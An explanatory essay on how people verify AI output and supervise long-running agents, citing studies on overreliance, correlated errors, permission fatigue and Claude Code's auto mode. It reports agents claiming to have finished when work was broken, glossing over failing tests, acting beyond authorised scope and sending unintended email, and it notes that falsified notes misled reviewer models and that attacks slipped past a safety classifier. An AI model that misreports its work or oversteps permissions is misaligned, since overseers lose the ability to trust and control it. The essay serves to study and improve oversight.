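Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same imbalance across the whole economy. They compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls quickly as companies build more data centres and collect more data. They write the cost of verifying it as

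wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ the reviewer's experience.

A programmer learns about some errors in milliseconds, but an investor may not learn for years that she backed the wrong company, and she remains answerable for the decision meanwhile. Experts can often foresee how a decision will turn out, but they are also paid more. If their pay rises faster with experience than their checking speed, verification becomes more expensive.

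Firms will automate a task once AI does it for less than a person's wage. This is safe only if checking the output also costs less than the task is worth. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that meet only the first condition the "Runaway Risk Zone", and they expect it to grow because computing power increases much faster than human time or experience. Wu (2026) describes unchecked work as hidden debt in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a presentation at a California state senator's town hall.

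Skipping the check can be rational. When the consultant catches a bad draft, she spends 240 minutes rewriting it but avoids a loss of 1,200 minutes. If four drafts in ten are bad and she catches 70% of them, a 45-minute review prevents an average loss of 269 minutes per draft. If a better model gets 95% of drafts right, the same review prevents an average loss of only 34 minutes, so she would save time by sending the drafts unread. But if the 1,200-minute figure leaves out what the client loses, she may skip a check that was worth doing.

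Some of the argument depends on how Catalini and colleagues set up their model. They assume that AI work nobody can affordably verify adds nothing to the economy's output, which is too pessimistic. Six in ten of the consultant's drafts are acceptable before she opens them, so a firm that sent them all unread would often send acceptable work. They also assume the formulas for the two costs rather than estimating them from data.

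Catalini and colleagues' definition of verification is a bigger problem. Once a machine can do a check, such as a unit test (a small program that programmers write to check whether a piece of code gives the right answer), they count it as production. This leaves only the hard checks as verification, so it is partly true by definition that verification stays expensive. But a firm cares about the total cost of getting reliable work, which can fall a great deal if machines take over the easy checks.

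AI may also make the remaining human checks easier. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Interviews suggested they did so partly because they had much more code to review. But 89% also checked whether AI-written review comments were valid, which added to their checking.

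Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems can share blind spots. Naito objects that a person who is accountable for the work would then be approving it by relying on a verifier that nobody has verified. Both objections are strong when the second AI replaces the reviewer, but weaker when it only finds the right page of a source for her to read, which saves her time and leaves the decision to her.

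For the consultant's briefing, a tool that cut her review from 45 minutes to 20 would lower the average total time from 261 minutes to 236, just under the four hours it takes to write by hand. But each percentage-point drop in the share of bad drafts she catches would add nearly 4 minutes to that average. If the tool made her read less carefully, so that she caught 63% of bad drafts instead of 70%, she would lose the 25 minutes it had saved.

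## Which ways of checking work?

Telling people to read more carefully does little about errors they miss even when reading carefully. Other methods change what the reader sees and when, or avoid relying on one reader's attention. Researchers have tested some of these methods in experiments, but the evidence for others is little more than common sense or long use in other kinds of work.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

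A reviewer who writes down her own answer first can compare it with the AI's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people as they make a decision so that they have to think. Some hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

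| Picked out the right ingredient | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those without AI. It also didn't significantly improve results across all questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the figures imply that people in the forcing groups did slightly worse when it was right (roughly 67% against 72%). Forcing is therefore most useful when accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one. For the consultant, wrongly doubting a market size wastes ten minutes, while wrongly accepting one may lead her client to enter the wrong country.

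The three versions did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay. Deciding first also didn't reliably protect the doctors in the trial on rare blood diseases.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity, but their evidence for it is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they didn't find the task harder or like the designs significantly less. However, people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a firm shouldn't choose a checking procedure by asking staff which one they prefer. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the forcing designs significantly improved results when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

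Before the consultant opens the heat-pump report, she can write down a rough market size and a list of subjects it has to cover. The list might help her notice the missing subsidy, which looking up figures would not do. But the list only helps if she thinks of subsidies, and the experiment did not test whether people could find omissions.

### Explanations that are quick to check

Most assistants give reasons for their answers without being asked. Readers often take these reasons as a sign that the answer is good, rather than using them to spot mistakes.

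In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Some answers were wrong, some came with explanations that gave supporting details, and some had links to sources. The explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

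Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without doing either. The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who worked out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time.

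When the AI chose a wrong exit, its route went through a wall. Highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes. It helped in large mazes, because following a coloured line is much easier than solving the maze. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help. In one version, the line turned blue from the point where it went through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

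Few claims in a business report are as easy to refute as a route that goes through a wall, but the principle still helps the consultant decide what to ask for. Three paragraphs on why the heat-pump market is worth €420 million would take longer to check than the figure itself. With a link to the right row of the table and any calculation written out, she could check the figure in a minute.

### Following the links

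In the Theta experiment, links to sources worked better than explanations. People with links accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. But the links helped with questions with a definite answer, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on such links.

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) studied checking in less controlled conditions in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, a study from City St George's, University of London. They watched 16 academic researchers, mostly doctoral students, spend half an hour on tasks they had already planned to do with an AI assistant. They didn't tell participants that the study was about verification, to avoid influencing their behaviour.

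Six of the 16 researchers put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or another piece of work. This saves them from checking material they never use, but by then they may have built an argument on the unchecked information. One participant checked one quotation, found it in the source and didn't check the next two. Researchers who knew a subject well noticed small discrepancies and looked them up, while those new to a subject, who often most needed to check, often checked nothing.

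Checking the source also failed in several ways. Some links didn't work or led to the wrong page. Participants searched papers for the assistant's exact words and found no match because the assistant had paraphrased the text. Some sources had relevant titles but didn't support the claim, which a reader could discover only by opening them. One participant rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

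The study can't show how many errors these researchers missed, and 16 people are too few to estimate how common each habit is. It does suggest that the consultant should check the citations on the day she receives the report, ask for the page or table row as well as the link, and treat a successful check as evidence about that citation only.

### Marking what the AI is unsure of

An assistant could also mark the claims it is least sure of, so that readers know what to check first. The simplest method highlights words or fragments of words (tokens) that the model gave a low probability. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites earlier research in which highlighting reduced overreliance in information searches. It also warns that readers can misunderstand the highlights, which show uncertainty about a token, not about the meaning of a sentence. For example, a model may give "roughly" a low probability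 because "about" would fit just as well, then give a false market size a high probability.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment with less encouraging results. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Marking the relations an answer asserted, such as between a cause and its effect, made people click on fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have used the marks instead of checking. Marking relations or the whole answer also made people less confident in their own final answers, which may be useful but doesn't correct errors.

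The consultant can reasonably look at marked claims first. She shouldn't treat the unmarked ones as checked.

### Showing the evidence first

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system for food scientists. The assistant draws on a database of relationships between foods, chemicals and diseases, which software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. VArify first shows a summary of the evidence it has retrieved. The answer appears once the user ticks a box to confirm that she has reviewed it. She can then examine the evidence in stages, from groups of foods to single relationships and the sentences they came from. If the system searched for the wrong thing, she can correct the search and run it again.

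The idea behind VArify came from a test of an ordinary chat window beside tables of evidence. The five participants tended to read the answer first and then look in the tables for support. Six food scientists later tried VArify. One doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, a chemical found in turmeric, and opened the source. It described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries. The same scientist noticed that VArify had replaced "heart disease" with the narrower "pulmonary heart disease", which explained why it had found so little.

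Both of these good catches depended on what the scientist already knew. Two of the six sometimes overlooked the box, and one found the delayed answer confusing. The study had no comparison group, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that VArify improves verification. A language model also writes the evidence summary, so an omission there could mislead the reader before she sees the answer. The system doesn't help when it hasn't retrieved a fact and the user doesn't know about it, and in the heat-pump report the missing fact could be the end of the subsidy.

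### Tests and reconciliations

Some checks don't need anyone to stay alert. A spreadsheet formula that adds up the market shares will flag a total of 115% as reliably on the hundredth report as on the first. Programmers' unit tests work the same way, and accountants reconcile accounts by comparing two records that should agree.

The consultant can check the market size against other figures in the report. If the report gives sales of 40,000 heat pumps at an average price of €6,000, the market was worth €240 million. A market size of €420 million would require sales of 70,000 or an average price of €10,500. The three figures can't all be right, though the calculation doesn't show which is wrong.

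In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) built automatic checks into a program that helps experts write damage reports on medical devices. The program uses fixed rules to compare the dates, identifiers and numbers in a draft with the source material. The rules accept the same date in a different format but flag an identifier that doesn't match. For ordinary sentences, it measures how similar their meaning is to the source. It detected more than 83% of the fabricated dates, numbers and similar items, and 72% of the fabrications in free text.

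Both rates are well above the share of errors that managers and doctors caught in the experiments described earlier. The comparison is loose because the errors were different and the results come from the developers' own evaluation of one system. Output can also match its source and still be wrong, because the source itself may be wrong.

The consultant should decide what to test, though the assistant can write the formulas. If the assistant has confused units sold with units installed, it may write a test that compares the report with the same wrong column, so the report will pass.

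### A second person

A colleague who wasn't involved may notice a gap more easily than the person who wrote the prompt, who knows what she meant and has probably been reading the assistant's answers for hours. However, the evidence that two people check better than one is mixed.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko asked students to find planted errors in a spreadsheet. Students working alone found about 63%, and groups of three found about 83%. If each person's chance of finding an error had been independent of the others', three people would have found about 95% between them (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that some errors were hard for everyone to find.

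Linda Skitka and colleagues reported a more discouraging result in *Automation bias and errors: Are crews better than individuals?* (2000). In a flight simulation, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice and to miss events that the automation had failed to report. Both crew members saw the same displays, much as two colleagues might read the same finished report.

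Breast screening, where a second radiologist often reads each mammogram, provides better evidence. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts (2008) pooled studies of this practice and found that programmes detected somewhat more cancers and called back fewer women for further tests when they used a second reading and had a way to settle disagreements. Because the studies looked at screening programmes, the benefit isn't limited to a short experiment.

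It probably helps if the second reader thinks about the client's question before seeing the draft. The consultant could give a colleague the question, ask what he would want to know before entering the market, and then show him the report. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI-written reports, but it combines a second reader with deciding first, and gives them two chances to think of the subsidy.

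### Random samples

When a document has too many claims to check, a reviewer can check a random sample and estimate how many of the others are wrong. Suppose she checks 30 randomly chosen claims in a very long report and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the claims is wrong, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If someone checks a sample of 30 claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked. Lowering it to 5% would take a sample of about 60 claims with no errors, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300.

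| True error rate | Chance that 30 random claims are all correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

This assumes she recognises every error in the sample. If she notices only 70% of them, the limit rises from about 10% to nearly 14%.

The heat-pump report has 60 figures, so a sample of 30 covers half of them, and a clean sample is slightly stronger evidence than it would be for a longer report. Even so, up to four of the other 30 figures could still be wrong. Sampling is also a poor way to find one serious mistake. If the market size is the only wrong figure, a sample of 30 has a 50% chance of including it.

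Before drawing a sample of claims to check, a worker should decide how many errors she will tolerate. Auditors do this too, and International Standard on Auditing 530 calls the limit the "tolerable rate of deviation". Otherwise she may be tempted to correct the one error she finds and send the report. In a long report, one error in a sample of 30 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 15%, so she should usually check the rest.

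Checkers should use a random-number generator to select which claims to check, since people tend to pick those that look interesting or easy. It also helps to sample different kinds of claims separately, because AI can do well on one kind and badly on another that seems no harder (the "jagged frontier"). Finding that 30 company addresses are correct is little evidence that the growth rates are right.

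### A different model as reviewer

A second AI model doesn't get tired and can read 20 pages in seconds, but research from 2025 suggests it will share many of the first model's mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. When a model judged other models' answers, it gave higher scores to models that resembled it.

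Shared errors weaken a check that compares two models' answers. In an invented example, suppose each model gets 10% of facts wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of facts. But suppose the second model is wrong on half of the facts that the first gets wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. They would then agree on a false answer for 3% of all facts, and a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would miss these errors.

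Using a model from a different company as the reviewer probably helps, but less than one might hope. Giving the reviewer the source document should help more, because it can then compare the output with that document instead of relying on what it learned in training. These experiments mostly used test questions with fixed answers, so they can't show how often two current models would miss the same fault in a market report.

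False information can also mislead a model that is checking work. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in 916 pairs of program functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. They also gave the models notes from an analysis program, some of which they had falsified. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered the detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

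Instructions to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The best one worked at first but failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new data. When models were given false assurances, checking each note separately and then showing the model which ones were false raised accuracy by 12 points for one model. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

This was a study of code, and the notes came from a program instead of another assistant. Even so, the consultant would be sensible to delete sentences such as "all figures have been verified against official statistics" before giving the report to a second model. She could then give the model one claim and one source at a time and ask for the passage that supports or contradicts the claim. She should still read that passage herself.

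### Will people keep doing it?

Buçinca's experiment took about 15 minutes and the maze experiments about 20. People may think harder the first time they have to wait for an answer, then learn to look at their phones until it appears. Lee and colleagues expect users to find ways around interruptions that contain no useful information, which is one reason they show evidence during the wait. They haven't followed anyone for long enough to find out whether this works.

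Second readings and automatic tests have been used in daily work for longer than the other methods here, though mostly outside AI-assisted writing. A firm that wants its staff to keep checking should probably begin with those two, and use cognitive forcing for the few decisions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

### Checking the heat-pump report

The consultant can't use every method on every page. Suppose the final advice depends on 12 of the 60 figures, including the market size, the average price and the past growth rates. She could divide the work like this:

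| Part of the report | What she does | Support for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and final advice | Lists the subjects it must cover and her own view before opening it | A trial of deciding first, but none on omissions |
| 15 citations and the 12 key figures | Opens every source and reads the relevant passage | A trial in which links reduced overreliance |
| Arithmetic in all 60 figures | Runs totals and reconciliations | Long use in software and accounting |
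| The other 48 figures | Checks 20 at random, and all of them if one is wrong | Probability theory |
| Growth forecast | Redoes it from the sales data, with and without the subsidy | Only sensible |
| Advice to buy an installation firm | Asks a colleague who knows the client and didn't write the prompt | Mixed trials outside AI |
| Building regulations | Asks a local expert, or leaves the section out | Only sensible |

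If she checks 20 of the 48 less important figures and all are correct, up to five of the others could still be wrong. She has to decide whether the client would accept that. A wrong founding date for a competitor probably does no harm, but a wrong price might. If it would, the price belongs among the key figures.

This procedure should catch the fabricated survey and the wrong market size, because she opens both sources. Redoing the forecast makes her ask why sales grew by 20% a year, which is her best chance of finding the faulty inference and the missing subsidy together. The advice to buy an installation firm is harder to check. Her colleague may know that the client is too heavily in debt, but she and her colleague can also both agree with bad advice.

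Neither of them can tell a good answer about building regulations from a bad one. Labelling the section "unverified" would be honest, but the client might still rely on it. If the decision doesn't depend on the regulations, she can cut the section. If it does, the report should tell the client to get local advice before buying anything.

The work might take her about 15 minutes for the list, 135 for the 27 sources at five minutes each, 40 for the sample and 60 for the forecast. The total is just over four hours, plus perhaps an hour of her colleague's time. This much work would be worthwhile for a report that takes a week to write by hand, but not for one she could write in a morning.

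She should keep a short record as she goes, with one line for each claim she checks: the source, the page or table row, what she compared, the result, and her initials. For the sample, she should record the number of claims, how she chose them, and the limit she set beforehand. She should also note which model she used and which parts nobody verified. If the client later finds a mistake, she can add it to the record and see whether she checked that claim and missed the error or never checked it.

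## What can a person supervise when an AI agent works alone for hours?

All of the consultant's checks so far begin with a finished report. But if an agent spent an afternoon producing it, the agent made hundreds of choices before there was a page to read, including which search terms to use, which of two statistics offices to rely on, which rows to drop, and which year's exchange rate to apply. The consultant sees only her request, the 20 pages, and perhaps a short summary of the steps, such as "collected and cleaned official data".

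### Mollick's wizards

Mollick described this change in *On Working with Wizards*, a September 2025 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He had gone from guiding and correcting a chatbot to making a vague request, waiting a few minutes and receiving something impressive that he had not helped make. He called this conjuring and compared the AI to a wizard whose magic works but whose methods stay hidden.

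In one example, Mollick gave GPT-5 Pro the first major paper of his academic career and asked it to criticise the methods, find better ones and apply them. The paper had taken him over a year to write and had passed peer review. In less than ten minutes, GPT-5 Pro produced a detailed critique, apparently based on new simulations. It pointed out a small error, involving numbers in two linked tables, that no one had noticed. Mollick confirmed the error, but he couldn't tell how GPT-5 Pro had found it or whether it had done everything else it reported.

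Mollick also gave Claude 4.1 Opus an old spreadsheet from a teaching exercise about a desk manufacturer and asked for a version about a cheese shop that taught the same lesson. He found no factual errors in the new spreadsheet, though he would have assumed fewer business days per year. Claude had fixed the spreadsheet twice while working, without being asked, and Mollick saw only summaries of its steps.

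He concluded that "competence and opacity rise together", and that people most need these systems for the tasks they are least able to verify. His examples only partly support this. The error in the tables was hard to find but easy to confirm once GPT-5 Pro pointed it out, so a more capable system can make some checks easier. The simulations support his claim better, because he would have needed the code and data to repeat them.

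### When is "useful enough" a good standard?

Mollick advises people to learn when to hand a whole task to AI, become good judges of the results, and "embrace provisional trust", meaning they should ask whether the work is useful enough for its purpose, not whether it is completely correct. His reason is that perfect verification is becoming impossible.

That is a sensible standard for the cheese shop. The business is imaginary, so it has no true number of business days, and a faulty formula would at worst confuse a class. The standard also works for the critique of his paper, if he treats the critique as a list of suggestions. A false suggestion would waste some of his time, but he would probably notice the error when he tried to use it.

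In both cases, Mollick can find out fairly easily that the work is wrong, and he bears most of the loss himself. Provisional trust is harder to defend when mistakes stay hidden, because nothing prompts the user to revise it. Mollick similarly points out that drivers soon notice when satellite navigation fails, whereas a user may never discover that an analysis is wrong. He wrote that he hadn't yet found an error in GPT-5 Pro's answers to his questions, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy if the errors are hard to find.

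Professional duties mostly rule out this standard when someone else would bear the loss. The Solicitors Regulation Authority requires every case named in court to be genuine, so a mostly accurate list of citations isn't acceptable there. But a solicitor could still use an agent's rough list to decide which cases to read first, then verify every case she cites. The list only has to be useful for that purpose, although she may never learn of a case it left out.

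The consultant has no regulator, but her client will spend money based on her figures and hasn't agreed to accept the risk that they're wrong. "Useful enough" may be an acceptable standard for a competitor's founding date, but not for the market size.

### Opacity is partly a design choice

A commenter on Mollick's essay replied that developers choose how much of an agent's work to show. In an agent, the model repeatedly requests actions, such as opening a file, and the surrounding software carries out each one and returns the result. Since every action passes through that software, the developer can display it.

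The reader watches Claude Code's steps as they happen and often interrupts. Sometimes the agent fails to get a test to pass, treats the failure as minor and starts to summarise its finished work, so the reader asks about the test. This problem seems common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, and 41% said the agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

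AI products differ in how much of their work they show. In Mollick's examples, Claude summarised its steps, GPT-5 Pro gave less detail, and NotebookLM showed almost nothing. But visible steps only help someone who has the time and knowledge to judge them. A consultant who watched an agent for six hours would save no time, and Mollick notes that following everything the agent did would require expertise in several fields. Only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions. A full log is probably most useful when the consultant has a specific question, such as which rows the agent dropped.

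### Where a person can step in

A person has five main opportunities to control an agent's work. Each catches different problems:

| Point of control | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | A misunderstood purpose; subjects the person knows the work must cover | Anything she didn't think of |
| Permissions | Actions outside set limits, such as sending email or deleting files | Bad choices within those limits |
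| Approval during the work | A wrong plan, or a risky step before it takes effect | Steps whose effects she can't see or doesn't understand |
| The log | Dropped rows, failed searches, skipped tests | The real reason for a choice; sources the agent never looked for |
| The result | Wrong figures, fabricated sources, weak arguments | Actions that left no trace in the document |

For the heat-pump report, the consultant could name the subjects to cover, give the agent a folder of sources that it can read but not change, and withhold access to her email so that it can't send the client an unfinished report. She could also have it stop for approval once it has collected the data. The agent could still carry the 20% growth rate forward to 2030, because permission settings can't prevent a bad forecast.

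Permissions can also remain in place after the user has forgotten them. In an August 2026 post on One Useful Thing, Mollick describes asking two agents to help with a task. One of them, which he had earlier allowed to send email, then emailed a colleague of his. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, which recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Permission that expired at the end of each task would have prevented the email to Mollick's colleague.

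Agents under test in 2026 sometimes acted beyond their authorised scope, so software should enforce important limits instead of leaving them to the instructions.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%.

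Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

This would be a reasonable way to supervise an agent, but the figures don't show how well it works, because nobody counted the mistakes that users failed to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, or let each turn run longer, which would leave more time to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

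The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The study therefore describes people who mostly stayed near their screens, not people who came back after six hours.

In other uses of Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible, but a single one, such as an email to the wrong client, can matter more than many harmless file edits.

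Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. An action can do damage that a code review won't reveal, such as exposing a password or deleting data.

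Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might be more likely both to hear of incidents and to approve quickly. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general.

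### Why approval becomes routine

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But it does show that a user usually gains little from reading a request.

Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times in an afternoon and one request is dangerous. A user who spends 30 seconds reading each request properly would need 100 minutes, and she would find nothing wrong with 199 of them. She is usually in the middle of other work, and each request holds up an agent that was meant to save her time. People stop paying attention to automated systems under these conditions.

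Anthropic had a research company test whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Some of the decline over time may come from differences between testers, since those who approve without reading probably get through more requests. Even so, 13.6% is a very low detection rate for a safeguard that many people rely on.

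Requests for approval are also hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those 105, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that file.

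People are more critical of requests they can understand. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. A plan is written in plain language and covers decisions the user cares about, such as whether to rewrite a whole module. Users may also reject plans because they have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they caught. Still, the consultant would do better to approve a one-page research plan and a list of sources than 200 separate downloads.

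### Rules and automatic approval

Anthropic's solution is "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and allowed only 6 that a tester rejected. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

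Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people leave it running longer. Its comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones auto mode blocked. In deliberately hostile tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the checking program missed 7% of attacks even after improvements, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that automatic checks are probably better than asking a tired user about every command.

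Users can also write rules in advance, such as "never send anything outside the company". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants' rules blocked fewer unauthorised actions than either approving each action or leaving approval to a model. People explicitly approved most of the unauthorised actions as they came up, so a rule that requires the user's approval only helps if the user reads the request.

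Products that learn from a user's past approvals have a related problem. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. If the consultant clicks "yes" 50 times because she is busy, the software may treat those clicks as a preference for no more approval requests.

### A factory without reviewers

Some companies have removed human review altogether. In February 2026, three engineers at StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to companies' systems, described their "Software Factory". Its rules, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), forbid people to write or review code. People specify what the software should do and which situations it must handle, and agents write and test the code until it passes.

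The tests take the place of a reviewer, so StrongDM made them unusually thorough. It writes "scenarios", each describing a user's task from beginning to end. It often stores them outside the code, much as a teacher keeps exam questions secret, which makes it harder for an agent to write code that passes the tests without working properly. The agents also work with imitations of outside services such as the messaging program Slack, so a failed test doesn't harm the real ones. Willison quotes StrongDM on his blog as suggesting that engineers have long wanted to test against such copies but held back from proposing them.

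However, a language model judges whether the software has satisfied a scenario, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* also points out that StrongDM makes security software. A test can show that an authorised employee can log in and that a known attack fails, but not that nobody will ever find a new way in.

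This approach suits work where people can describe a correct result in advance, test it easily and often, and undo a failure before it harms anyone. For example, a program can check a file conversion by comparing every record before and after. Mollick mentions routine software tests and data cleaning. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test before release, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort.

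The heat-pump report is partly suitable. Tests could confirm that the market shares add up to 100% and that every figure matches its source. But the client may not know for years whether buying an installation firm was a good idea, and finding out then won't undo the purchase.

### Agents that ask for help

In his August 2026 post, Mollick accepts that StrongDM's approach makes sense for some software but doesn't think most organisations should try to minimise human involvement. He and his wife, the researcher Lilach Mollick, propose a "Twilight Factory", where agents do most of the work but contact people when involving them would improve it. One agent coordinates the work, and another decides when to involve a person. The Mollicks give four reasons for doing so:

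- **Approval.** Agents should ask before they spend money, contact outsiders or open sensitive material.
- **Expertise.** They should consult someone who knows more about part of the task.
- **Variety.** In a study that Mollick worked on, AI produced more commercially viable ideas than groups of people did, but its ideas were very similar to each other.
- **Interest.** If agents make all the interesting decisions, people are left with approvals and failures, and may lose the chance to develop their judgement.

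Approval is the easiest of these to build, because software can recognise a payment or an outgoing email. Asking for expertise is harder, because the agent has to recognise that it needs help. An agent that hasn't come across the heat-pump subsidy, for example, won't ask the consultant for its end date. There is some evidence that agents can recognise when they need help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

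The design could also bring back the problem of too many requests. People would keep reading the agent's questions only if they were few enough and interesting enough. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

A reader of Mollick's post doubted that managers would preserve the enjoyable parts of work if doing so made automation less efficient. The objection is strongest for variety and interest, because their benefits are hard to measure. Managers have a more obvious reason to want agents to ask before spending the company's money.

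### What professional guidance says about agents

Most professional guidance on AI is about documents, but some newer guidance covers agents. The Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies*, from May 2026, supports AI where it benefits clients or the running of a practice. According to Legal Cheek (2026), it rates agents as high-risk and tells barristers to approach them with "absolute caution". It also rates drafting text as high-risk, so a barrister can't tell from the rating alone how much more closely to watch an agent than a chatbot.

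The Financial Reporting Council's (2026) guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits identifies three risks: the output may be deficient, people may misuse it, or the audit method may not comply with the standards. Its remedies include good system design, certification, staff training and a human in the loop. These remedies are closer to what agents require, because many of the controls have to be in place before the agent starts work.

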